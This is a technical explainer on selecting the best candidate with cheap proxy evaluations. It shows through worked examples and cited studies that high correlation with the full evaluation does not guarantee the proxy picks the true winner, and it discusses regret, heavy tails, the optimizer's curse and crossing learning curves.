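# Choosing the best candidate with cheap evaluations: why a high correlation does not guarantee the right winner

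## What a cheap evaluation is and what it means to choose by it

A cheap evaluation is a measurement that people use in place of a better one that costs too much to repeat for every option. Engineers compare many designs in a rough simulation and run the accurate simulation on only a few. Machine-learning teams train small models on a range of datasets to choose the dataset for a large model. Engineers call the two kinds of evaluation low-fidelity and high-fidelity, and machine-learning researchers usually call the cheap one a proxy.

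A cheap evaluation can put nearly every pair of candidates in the right order and still put the wrong candidate first. People usually justify trusting a cheap evaluation by pointing out that its scores correlate strongly with those of the full evaluation, but the correlation describes all the candidates, and the person choosing wants only one of them.

### The choice problem

Each candidate x in a finite set has a full score f(x), which defines how good it is, and a cheap score g(x). Higher is better for both, so a raw measurement that is an error or a loss has its sign flipped. The true winner, argmax f, is the candidate with the largest full score, and the cheap winner, argmax g, is the one with the largest cheap score. The chooser has the resources to evaluate g for every candidate but f for only a few, or for none. Choosing by the cheap evaluation means picking the cheap winner and accepting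 whatever full score it has.

Researchers choose by cheap evaluations because fully evaluating every candidate takes too much time or money. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which training a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on a collection of small pictures takes more than two hours on a cloud machine. A search over settings needs many such runs. Training a language model takes far more computation, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a full-scale model on every candidate dataset as prohibitively expensive.

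Someone also has to define the full score, f. Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset's full score should be its result after engineers have tuned the training settings for that dataset, because that is what happens in practice. Most published comparisons instead hold the settings fixed, and the true winner can differ between the two definitions.

The full evaluation f can itself be an approximation. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one accurate enough for the task at hand, and a low-fidelity model as one that estimates the same output less accurately. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) studies genetic circuits, sets of genes engineered to compute a logical function inside a cell. Its full scores come from a simulator that combines laboratory measurements of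 single gates, and the whole circuit is not tested in the laboratory. Any loss from choosing badly is measured relative to those simulated scores.

### Ways to make an evaluation cheap

Most cheap evaluations in machine learning cut down the training run.

- Fewer training steps. Neural networks learn in repeated passes over their data, called epochs. Franceschi and colleagues plot the error of one small network under many settings after each epoch. The poor settings stand apart from the good ones after only a few epochs, but finding the best setting reliably often means running the leaders to the end.
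- Less data. The same survey shows a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained on growing subsets of a collection of handwritten digits. The order of the settings stays fairly stable from one subset to the next.
- A smaller model. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 text collections. Anyone can therefore check whether the collection that wins with 150 million parameters also wins with a billion.

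Other cheap evaluations leave the candidate alone and shorten the test, or replace it.

- Fewer test items. Studies of several widely used language-model benchmarks found that under 20% of the items can give results close to those of the full set, according to Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers. A benchmark of teamwork among AI agents, which Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, introduced, has 240 tasks; a 40-task subset needs 17% of the runs.
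- A coarser simulator. Flow simulations divide space into small cells, and larger cells mean less computing. In *Projection-based multifidelity linear regression for data-scarce applications* (2025), a coarse simulation of the air pressure on a hypersonic vehicle costs 1/127 as much as the fine one.
- A learned predictor. Deng and Xiao (2026), in *From Regression to Inference*, take about 423,000 neural-network designs, fit a predictor to the measured accuracy of 172 of them, and use it to rank the rest. The predictor's inputs are simple features such as the number of connections and parameters.

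Some cheap evaluations do not estimate f. The cheap simulator in Flynn's study predicts a circuit's steady-state response but leaves out the load the circuit puts on the cell's metabolism. If the chooser cares about cell growth, running the same simulator more precisely will not help.

### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. With f̄ and ḡ for the average full and cheap scores, and sums over all candidates,

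r = Σ (f(x) − f̄)(g(x) − ḡ) / √[ Σ (f(x) − f̄)² · Σ (g(x) − ḡ)² ].

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, and adding a constant to every cheap score leaves it unchanged.

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two candidates tie and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks, then for n candidates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of candidates. Let C be the number that both evaluations put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

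τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Decision accuracy, the measure that Magnusson and colleagues use, is the share of pairs in the right order, C / (n(n − 1)/2). Without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means the cheap evaluation gets 80% of pairs right. Ties need a convention, and *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) counts a tied pair as wrong.

All of these measures cover the whole set of candidates, so misordering the two worst lowers tau by the same amount as misordering the two best. Top-k overlap considers only the top of each ranking. It is the fraction of the k best candidates by full score that are also among the k best by cheap score.

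### Measures of loss

Regret is what the chooser gives up by taking the cheap winner:

regret = max f − f(argmax g).

The regret is zero if the cheap winner is the true winner or ties with it. Dividing the regret by the range of full scores, max f − min f, gives the normalised regret, which runs from 0 for the best candidate to 1 for the worst. For Flynn's circuits, choosing by the cheap simulator gives an average normalised regret of 0.37, compared with an expected 0.54 for a random pick, so the simulator helps, but not by much.

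Flynn also reports absolute regret, because normalised regret can make a small loss look large when the range is narrow. In one group of circuits, the candidates hardly differ, and the worst normalised regret is 0.87. The absolute loss is only 0.085 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.2.

Often the chooser can run the full evaluation on a few candidates. They can then rank all the candidates by cheap score, fully evaluate the top k, and keep the best of those. Screening regret measures how far that pick falls short of the true winner. Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, use it to check whether a problem needs anything more elaborate than a ranked list.

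Every measure here except the cheap ranking requires full scores, so people compute these measures on a smaller set of candidates that already have them. Regret on such a set can understate the real loss because, as *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026) points out, a larger set may contain a better candidate that nobody has measured.

### Six candidates

Suppose that six candidates have these scores.

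| Candidate | Full score | Cheap score | Rank by full score | Rank by cheap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 66 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 72 | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 78 | 58 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 84 | 66 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 90 | 64 | 1 | 2 |

The cheap scores are about 20 points lower than the full scores, but a constant shift does not change the ranking. The full scores average 75 and the cheap scores 54.33. The products of the paired deviations from these averages sum to 558, and the squared deviations sum to 630 for the full scores and 523.33 for the cheap ones. The Pearson correlation is therefore 558 / √(630 × 523.33) ≈ 0.97.

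Only E and F swap places, each moving one rank, so Σ d² = 2 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Of the 15 pairs, 14 are in the right order, so Kendall's tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87 and decision accuracy is 14/15, or 93%.

The cheap winner is E and the true winner is F, even though most people would be happy with a cheap evaluation like that. Regret is 90 − 84 = 6 points, and since the full scores span 30 points, normalised regret is 0.2. The top-1 overlap is 0 and the top-2 overlap is 1, so running the full evaluation on E and F would reduce the screening regret to zero.

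The same mistake can occur at the bottom of the table. If the full scores stay the same and the cheap scores from A to F are 42, 40, 48, 54, 60 and 66, the evaluation swaps A and B, the cheap winner is F, and regret is zero. This is the first example turned upside down, so Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and decision accuracy are all unchanged, and no threshold on any of these four measures could separate the two cases.

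With more candidates, the same regret can occur at an even higher correlation. Ye and Zhang prove that for any N ≥ 3 candidates and any regret M, there are scores for which the cheap winner has regret M while rho is 1 − 12/(N(N² − 1)) and tau is 1 − 4/(N(N − 1)). Their construction swaps the best two candidates, as with E and F above, and ranks the rest correctly. With N = 6, the formulas give the 0.94 and 0.87 above. With N = 100, they give 0.99999 and 0.9996, and the regret is still M. If the other 98 candidates are only slightly worse than the cheap winner, it is nearly as bad as the worst candidate.

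That example is a deliberate worst case, but the same thing happens with real candidates. In one task, Lee and colleagues searched 608 porous crystals, only two of which come within 1% of the optimum. The cheap and full scores have a rank correlation of 0.998, but screening by cheap score still left a regret of 4.52, which the best learned method reduced to 0.41. The problem also occurs in the search for neural network designs. In *Multi-fidelity Neural Architecture Search with Knowledge Distillation*, Trofimov, Klyuchnikov and colleagues (2020) write that the design with the best cheap score is typically not the one with the best full score (argmax g ≠ argmax f), "even when correlation is large".

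Of two cheap evaluations, the one with the higher correlation does not reliably lead to the better choice. Deng and Xiao compared predictors by fully evaluating the top 30 designs that each one proposed. The predictor with a tau of 0.68 led to a test accuracy of 93.93%, while their own, with a tau of 0.57, led to 94.09%. The best possible was 94.32%. The difference between the two results is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, so the clearly higher tau does not seem to have improved the choice.

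A limit on the largest error does give a guarantee. If g(x) is within ε of f(x) for every candidate, the cheap winner's full score is at least its cheap score minus ε. Its cheap score is at least the true winner's cheap score, which is at least max f − ε. So regret is at most 2ε, and if the true winner leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, the cheap evaluation must pick it. Ye and Zhang derive both results. In the six-candidate example, adding 22 to every cheap score reduces the largest error to 4, the lowest a constant shift can achieve. Regret is therefore at most 8, and it is actually 6. F leads E by only 6, which is less than 8, so the bound does not guarantee that the cheap evaluation picks F.

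### Why regret matters more than identity

Picking a different winner does not always matter much. If F's full score were 84.5 instead of 90, with the rest of the table unchanged, the cheap evaluation would still pick E, but regret would fall to half a point, or 0.02 normalised. If F's full score were 120, regret would rise to 36 points, or 0.6 normalised. Rho, tau and decision accuracy would be the same in both cases because the ranks do not change. Pearson correlation would be 0.997 with the score of 84.5 and 0.78 with the score of 120.

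The best candidates are often nearly tied. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) compares ways of collecting feedback under a simple proxy and under a fuller model. For one family of designs, tau is about 0.9, yet the proxy and the fuller model often rank different designs first. Regret is still below 2% of the gap between the best and worst designs, because several good designs perform almost equally well. Two runs of the fuller model also often produce different winners, so judging the proxy by its share of correct picks would make it look worse than it is.

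There is a similar case among the 18 models in Wu and colleagues' teamwork benchmark. On all 240 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon comes first with 76.6 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 76.5. On the 80 tasks that the researchers keep private, GPT-6 Astra comes first and Gemini 4 Argon third. Someone who ran only those 80 tasks would save two thirds of the work but wrongly pick GPT-6 Astra. Its full score is only 0.1 points below the best model's, while the best and worst models are 57.5 points apart.

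## How often the cheap winner is the true winner at a given correlation

Ye and Zhang's construction shows how bad a choice can be at a given correlation. How bad it usually is depends on the distribution of the scores. The simplest model treats the n candidates as independent draws from a population in which the cheap and full scores are bivariate normal, so each score follows a bell curve and the average full score rises in a straight line with the cheap score. After rescaling, both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the Pearson correlation r fully describes their relationship.

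### The expected loss

In this model a candidate's full score is

f = r·g + √(1 − r²)·e,

where g is the cheap score and e is a standard normal variable independent of g, which stands for everything the cheap evaluation misses. The cheap winner has the largest g. Since e plays no part in the choice, it averages zero for the cheap winner, as it does for any other candidate. The cheap winner's expected full score is therefore r·m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The true winner's expected full score is m_n, so

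expected regret = (1 − r)·m_n.

The expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws is m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its distribution function. This is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 candidates, the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24.

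The table shows expected regret in standard deviations of the full score.

| Correlation r | Pairs in the right order | Regret, n = 10 | Regret, n = 100 | Regret, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Expected regret grows slowly with the number of candidates, because m_n never exceeds √(2 ln n). The worst of n candidates has an expected full score of −m_n, so the expected range of scores is 2m_n, and expected regret is always (1 − r)/2 of that range. At r = 0.9 this is 5%, whether there are 10 candidates or 1,000. A random pick has an expected full score of zero and therefore an expected regret of m_n. Choosing by a cheap evaluation with r = 0.9 avoids 90% of that expected loss.

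Adding candidates from the same population also improves the pick. At r = 0.9, the cheap winner of 1,000 candidates has an expected full score of 2.92, compared with 2.51 for the true winner of 100. Someone who can run either 100 full evaluations or 1,000 cheap ones gets a higher expected full score from the cheap ones when r is above about 0.77.

These are averages, and the regret from a single choice is often zero and occasionally several times the average. At r = 0.9, the part of the full score that the cheap evaluation does not predict has a standard deviation of 0.44, which is larger than the expected regret in any of the three columns.

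### The chance of picking the true winner

For one candidate to win on both scores, all the others must fall below it on both. If its scores are x and y, each of the others does so with probability Φ_r(x, y), the joint distribution function. Any of the n candidates could be the double winner, so the chance that the cheap and true winners are the same is

p_n = n ∫∫ φ_r(x, y) Φ_r(x, y)^(n−1) dx dy,

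where φ_r is the joint density. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, use the general form of this equation to study weather, where the question is whether one storm caused the record rainfall at two stations. They point out that stretching or squeezing either scale leaves the probability unchanged as long as the order stays the same. The result therefore also covers a cheap score that is a curved function of a normal one.

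With two candidates the integral has a simple solution. The difference between their cheap scores and the difference between their full scores are also bivariate normal with correlation r, and the two differences have the same sign with probability

p_2 = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At r = 0.9, the probability of picking the better of two candidates is 0.86. The same formula applies to any pair within a larger set, so it also gives the expected decision accuracy. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al.) reports a decision accuracy of 80% for small training runs, which corresponds to r = sin(0.3π), or about 0.81.

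For larger sets, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses simulation to find the correlation at which the cheap winner is the true winner half the time. That correlation is 0.78 for 10 candidates, 0.85 for 20, 0.90 for about 70 and 0.91 for 100. A cheap evaluation that orders 80% of pairs correctly therefore has a 50% chance of finding the best of 13 candidates, and a smaller chance with more.

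For any r below 1, the chance tends to zero as n grows. A rough calculation shows how fast. Let t be the level that a single score exceeds with probability 1/n, which means that e^(−t²/2) is about 1/n if slower-changing factors are ignored. A double winner needs both scores to be near t or above it, so their sum must reach about 2t. The sum has variance 2(1 + r), and it reaches 2t with probability of roughly e^(−t²/(1+r)), or n^(−2/(1+r)). With n candidates, the chance that any of them does so is about

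n · n^(−2/(1+r)) = n^(−(1−r)/(1+r)),

apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of n. At r = 0.9 the exponent is only −1/19, so a thousandfold increase in n lowers this term by about 30%. The logarithmic factors lower the chance further, and at practical sizes they matter more than the power of n does.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1/n as the limiting rate for the chance that the cheap winner is the true winner, but that rate is right only for r = 0. The paper's own simulations fit the slower rate. At r = 0.25, going from 10 candidates to 20 lowers the chance from 0.179 to 0.111, a fall of 38%. The slower rate, with its logarithmic factor, predicts a fall of 37%, while a 1/n rate predicts 50%.

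The chance declines to zero under the normal distribution, but it need not under other distributions with the same correlation. Dombry and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the chance converges to a limit as n grows. The limit is zero if the two maxima become independent, as they do in the bivariate normal model, and one if they become identical. Between these cases, it equals the Kendall's tau of the limiting distribution of the two maxima. A correlation computed over all candidates does not measure this link between extremes, which researchers call tail dependence.

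One wrong winner is therefore weak evidence against a cheap evaluation. With enough candidates, even a correlation of 0.9999 will usually produce one.

### Why the tails come apart

Gregory Lewis notes in *Why the tails come apart* that the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best, though the best players also serve fast. Some cases like this may involve a real trade-off, such as very tall basketball players losing agility. But Lewis argues that the pattern is too common for trade-offs to be the whole explanation, and that it follows from any imperfect correlation.

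The first version of the argument uses a scatter plot. The points of two correlated scores fill an ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. An ellipse has no sharp corner at the top right, so its rightmost point is lower than its highest point. In the normal model, an ellipse that extends a distance c to the right has its rightmost point at height rc, and the same factor r appears in the cheap winner's expected full score. Lewis adds that the sample must be large enough to fill the bulges on either side of the missing corner, and that a stronger correlation requires a larger sample.

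In the second version, suppose that wealth is the sum of two independent and equally important traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Very few people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, so probably none of them is also exceptionally conscientious, and their typical total is 4. For every ten of them, several hundred people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence. About 2% of these are also at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which gives them totals of 5 or more. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though the smaller group is richer on average. A cheap evaluation that measures only some of what makes a candidate good has the same problem. Few candidates get the highest scores, and some of the many just below them are much better in ways the evaluation doesn't measure.

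Lewis's third version treats the cheap scores and the full scores as two arrows in a space with one dimension per candidate. After the mean is subtracted from each set, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. (Lewis writes R-squared, but the cosine is r.) A correlation of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, and even 0.9 means an angle of 26°. When the angle is 60°, moving four units along the cheap arrow moves only two units along the full one, so a candidate with a cheap score of +4 has an expected full score of +2. The gap between these two scores grows in proportion to the cheap score.

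The cheap winner is still the best bet. Lewis points out that one of the other options is probably better, but nobody knows which.

### Correlation within a shortlist

A team that has already dropped its weak candidates will find that the cheap evaluation correlates less well with the full one among those that remain. Let u be the standard deviation of the cheap scores in the shortlist divided by their standard deviation in the whole population. The part of the full score that the cheap score explains has variance r²u² within the shortlist, while the unexplained part still has variance 1 − r². The correlation within the shortlist is therefore

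r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is 0.95 and the shortlist has one fifth of the original spread, r′ is 0.19 / √(0.0975 + 0.0361), or about 0.52. If the shortlist's scores are roughly normal, the share of pairs in the right order falls from 90% to about 67%.

Shortlisting from a normal population rarely cuts the spread to one fifth. The top tenth by cheap score keeps 41% of the spread, which lowers a correlation of 0.95 to 0.78. The top hundredth keeps 31%, which lowers the same correlation to 0.69. A fall to one fifth is more likely when the original population included very bad candidates, such as failed training runs, because these can account for most of the spread. The formula still applies if the relationship is linear and the errors are equally large across the whole range.

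The correlation is lower within the shortlist because the candidates differ less from one another, while the cheap evaluation's errors stay the same size. A narrow slice from the middle of the population would show the same drop. Someone choosing among strong candidates should therefore discount a correlation measured on a much more varied set.

### When extreme scores are common

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. But many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a value beyond x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. How heavy tails affect the choice depends on whether candidate quality or the cheap evaluation's error has the heavier tail.

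Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out both cases for a cheap score equal to true quality plus an independent error. They study reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings of a language model's answers. They ask what happens to the expected true quality of candidates whose cheap score exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises without limit.

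- If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality falls back to the population average. A very high score is then almost always the result of one very large error.
- If the error has a light enough tail, such as a normal one, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality rises without limit.

These theorems also apply to a cheap winner. Given the runner-up's cheap score, the winner is a random draw from all possible candidates that score higher. The runner-up's score is the threshold, and it rises as n grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a cheap winner from a large enough set is therefore no better on average than a random pick, although a moderately high cheap score still indicates a better candidate.

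Even when the correlation is high, rare errors of limited size can often decide the winner. Suppose that quality is standard normal and the cheap score is exactly right, except that each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that adds 5 points to its score. The correlation is 0.988. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that the fault affects at least one, and 5 extra points are usually enough to win. About six times in ten, the cheap winner wins because of the fault. Expected regret is about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 in the normal model at the same correlation.

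Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The researchers also think that real errors probably depend on quality, which would violate the independence assumption behind both theorems.

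Heavy-tailed quality has the opposite effect, because it puts the best candidate far ahead of the rest. Among 100 candidates with normally distributed quality, the best leads the runner-up by 0.36 standard deviations on average. If quality instead follows a power law, with a probability 1/v³ of exceeding v, the average lead is about 2.4 standard deviations. At r = 0.9, the error in the cheap score has a standard deviation of about 0.48 on the same scale. Errors of that size often reorder the leaders in the normal case, but much less often in the power-law case. As n grows, the lead under the power law keeps growing while the largest normal errors hardly grow, so the chance that the cheap winner is the true winner tends to one. With an exponential tail, which lies between the two cases, the typical lead stays the same size and the chance settles between zero and one.

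### Asking for a good candidate instead of the best

Because the best candidate is so hard to identify, Yu-Chi Ho, an engineer at Harvard, and colleagues proposed in 1992 that people with noisy simulations should aim for an easier goal. In their method, ordinal optimisation, the chooser accepts any candidate from a "good enough" set, such as the top 5%, and selects several candidates instead of one. Ho called this "goal softening".

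Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, measure success by the alignment probability, which is the chance that at least k of the s selected candidates are among the g truly best. Even a random selection does surprisingly well. The chance that s random picks from N candidates include at least one of the top g is

1 − C(N − g, s) / C(N, s),

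where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 candidates, 48 random picks have a 90% chance of including one of the top 48, and 67 have a 99% chance of including one of the top 67. Lau and Ho compare this to the birthday paradox, in which a small group of people is likely to contain two with the same birthday because there are so many possible pairs.

A cheap evaluation improves on these odds. In one of Lau and Ho's examples, a single server visits ten queues in turn, and a policy sets how many jobs it handles at each queue before moving on. They simulated 1,000 policies until 16,753 jobs had arrived, which was long enough to separate the policies, and counted the 20 best as good enough. They then checked the ranking after only 161 arrivals, about 1% of the full run. According to their tables, selecting 65 policies at that point would give a 95% chance of including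 at least one of the 20 best. The 65 selected included six of them. The policy ranked first was not among the 20 best, and the true winner was 59th. After 330 arrivals, the recommended selection was 47 policies, which included ten of the 20 best, and the true winner ranked first.

In *Ordinal Optimisation for Continuous Problems under Gaussian Noise*, Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2019) extend the method to infinite populations, such as all possible settings of an engine controller. They calculate the chance that at least one of the m top-scoring candidates out of n is in the best fraction α of the population. For any distribution of quality and noise, this chance lies between 1 − (1 − α)^m, the chance if the m candidates were picked at random, and 1 − (1 − α)^n, the chance that any of the n candidates is in that fraction.

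In one of their examples, n is 100, m is 5, α is 5% and the noise is as large as the real differences, so r is 0.71. The chance of success is 0.90, between the two limits of 0.23 and 0.99. The cheap winner alone is in the top 5% about 56% of the time. At r = 0.9 that rises to about 86%, but the chance that it is the best of the 100 is still slightly less than half.

As n grows, the chance of finding the single best candidate falls towards zero, while under normal noise the chance of finding one in the top 5% rises towards one. The second chance rises because the top 5% threshold stays at 1.64 standard deviations above average, and the cheap winner's expected full score, r·m_n, eventually passes any fixed threshold.

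However, "good enough" refers to a candidate's rank, not its value. Lau and Ho point out that, with ten billion possible designs, a member of the top 1% can still be 100 million places from the best. If a few candidates are much better than all the others, a place in the top 5% may be worth little. Lau and Ho also warn that aiming for something like the top 0.1% takes a great many samples when good designs are rare. They advise defining "good enough" according to what the designer knows about how quality is distributed.

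### Why the winning score is too high

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the cheap winner, the option with the highest estimate, is also worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

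Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixes a mistake in the simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. With the values two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the chance of picking the best is 92%.

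A cheap winner that falls well short of its cheap score may still be a good choice, because disappointment and regret measure different things. Suppose the cheap score is the full score plus an unbiased normal error, with r = 0.9 and 100 candidates. The cheap winner has an expected cheap score of 2.79 and an expected full score of 2.26, so the expected disappointment is 0.53. The true winner's expected full score is 2.51, so the expected regret is only 0.25.

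Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy that estimate is. In this example the correction multiplies every cheap score by r², or 0.81, which turns 2.79 into 2.26. The winner stays the same because all the scores shrink by the same factor. If the cheap evaluation is noisier for some candidates, their scores shrink more and the order can change. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) describes a 2007 article that also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the true values as draws from a shared distribution.

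Repeating the whole search does not reveal that the highest score is inflated. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) considers a search over 2,981 candidates, all with a true value of zero, each scored on 100 fresh observations. Across repetitions, the score of a candidate chosen in advance averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.100, while the highest score averages 0.354 with a standard deviation of only 0.033. Two teams that run this search separately will therefore report nearly the same highest score, and both scores will be about 0.35 too high. The chance that the teams pick the same candidate is 1 in 2,981, or 0.03%.

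Biau made the candidates equally good to isolate the effect of searching, so picking a different one does no harm here, but believing the winning score does, because it is too high. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, this excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because a shared error raises or lowers every score equally. The chance of picking the same candidate twice stays at 1 in 2,981. Evaluating the chosen candidate on new data removes the excess, provided that nobody uses the new result to choose again.

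## Why a cheap evaluation favours some candidates over others

The normal model treats everything the cheap evaluation misses as chance. Real errors have causes, and some of them help the same candidates every time. Splitting the cheap score into parts separates these errors from noise:

g(x) = a + b·f(x) + d(x) + e.

Here a is a shift that all candidates share, and b is a positive number that converts differences in full score into differences in cheap score. The systematic error d(x) depends on the candidate and stays the same when someone repeats the evaluation. The noise e changes with each repetition and averages zero. For two candidates x and y, the difference in cheap scores is

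g(x) − g(y) = b·[f(x) − f(y)] + [d(x) − d(y)] + [e(x) − e(y)].

The shift a cancels, as in the six-candidate example, and so does any part of d that x and y have in common.

*Noisy Blackbox Optimization with Multi-Fidelity Queries* (Sen, Kandasamy and Shakkottai, 2018) uses a similar model, in which a cheap score has noise and a bias that shrinks as the evaluation gets more expensive. Its example is an image classifier trained on about 1,000 pictures instead of 50,000. The paper bounds the total bias, which includes the accuracy that every candidate loses on the smaller set, so the bound can greatly overstate the harm to a choice. That harm depends on how much d varies between candidates. Without noise, the cheap winner can beat the true winner on the cheap score only if its advantage in d makes up for its lower full score, so regret is at most (max d − min d)/b.

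### What repetition can and cannot fix

Averaging m repetitions divides the variance of the noise by m but does not change d. Suppose that x is truly 1 point better than y, that b is 1, and that the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2. If d is equal for both, x scores higher 64% of the time with a single evaluation of each, and 92% of the time with the average of 16. If d instead gives y an advantage of 2 points, x scores higher 36% of the time with a single evaluation and only 8% with the average of 16, so the extra evaluations make the wrong choice more likely.

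An advantage of 2 points in d is harmless between candidates that are 20 points apart. It matters most among the leaders, whose full scores are often close together. In a random sample from a bell curve, the leaders are actually further apart than the candidates in the middle. But people often choose among versions of a design that they have already tuned, and the full score is nearly flat around the best setting. If s is the setting and s* the best one, then near the peak

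f(s) ≈ f(s*) − (k/2)(s − s*)²,

where k measures how sharp the peak is. If d rises with slope δ there, the cheap score peaks at s* + δ/(bk) instead of s*, and regret is δ²/(2b²k). Almost any systematic error therefore moves the winner, but halving its slope cuts the regret to a quarter.

Wang and Kanamori (2026) measured a peak of this kind in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. They trained language models with 200 million parameters and varied the number of passes over a fixed collection of medical text. The loss was lowest with eleven passes, only 0.003 higher with ten, and 0.044 higher with eight.

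A wrong pick can therefore be only slightly worse than the best candidate, as it was among the subscription-box designs. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared seven ways of selecting training examples. The one that worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters came second for a model with 7 billion, 0.02 points behind the best.

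### Crossing learning curves

A learning curve shows how a candidate's loss falls as it gets more data or computation. Suppose that two candidates have the losses

A = 1.0 + 4/√C and B = 1.2 + 2/√C,

where C is the amount of computation. B learns faster at first, but A has the lower limit. The curves cross at C = 100, where both losses are 1.4.

| Computation C | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
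| 25 | 1.8 | 1.6 | B |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Tie |
| 400 | 1.2 | 1.3 | A |

If the full evaluation uses C = 400 and the cheap one C = 25, A's loss is 0.6 higher in the cheap evaluation and B's is 0.3 higher. With b = 1, the shared shift is the average of these, 0.45. The rest is systematic error, which raises A's loss by 0.15 and lowers B's by 0.15. This gives B an advantage of 0.3, which is more than A's true lead of 0.1, so B wins the cheap evaluation by 0.2. A bigger lead in a smaller run is no safer, because at C = 4 B leads by 0.8 and is still the worse candidate.

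Wang and Kanamori write this as an exact identity. The gain from switching to the small run's loser equals how much more the loser improves than the winner between the two sizes, minus the winner's lead in the small run. Here that is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Repeating the small run gives a better estimate of the 0.2 but gives no information about the 0.3.

Real learning curves cross much more often for some candidates than for others. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) recorded learning curves for 24 classification algorithms on up to 265 datasets in *LCDB 1.1*. They picked five algorithms whose curves often cross and five whose curves rarely do. They ran successive halving on each group, a method that tests all candidates on a little data, drops the worst, and repeats with more data. It nearly always found the best or second-best algorithm in the group whose curves rarely cross. In the other group, it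 missed both about 80% of the time when it started from 16 training examples. Starting from 59 examples narrowed the gap between the groups, which suggests that many of the harmful crossings happen very early.

These groups were deliberately chosen to be extreme, so the 80% is not a typical failure rate. Yan and colleagues also report that about 14% of their curves are badly behaved, meaning that they have odd shapes, such as those where more data makes the error worse. That figure doesn't measure how often curves cross, because two smooth curves can also cross, as A and B do.

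The ranking of neural networks can also reverse with more training data. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image classifier DenseNet121 does significantly better than MobileNetV2 after training on 24 medical images and significantly worse after training on 240.

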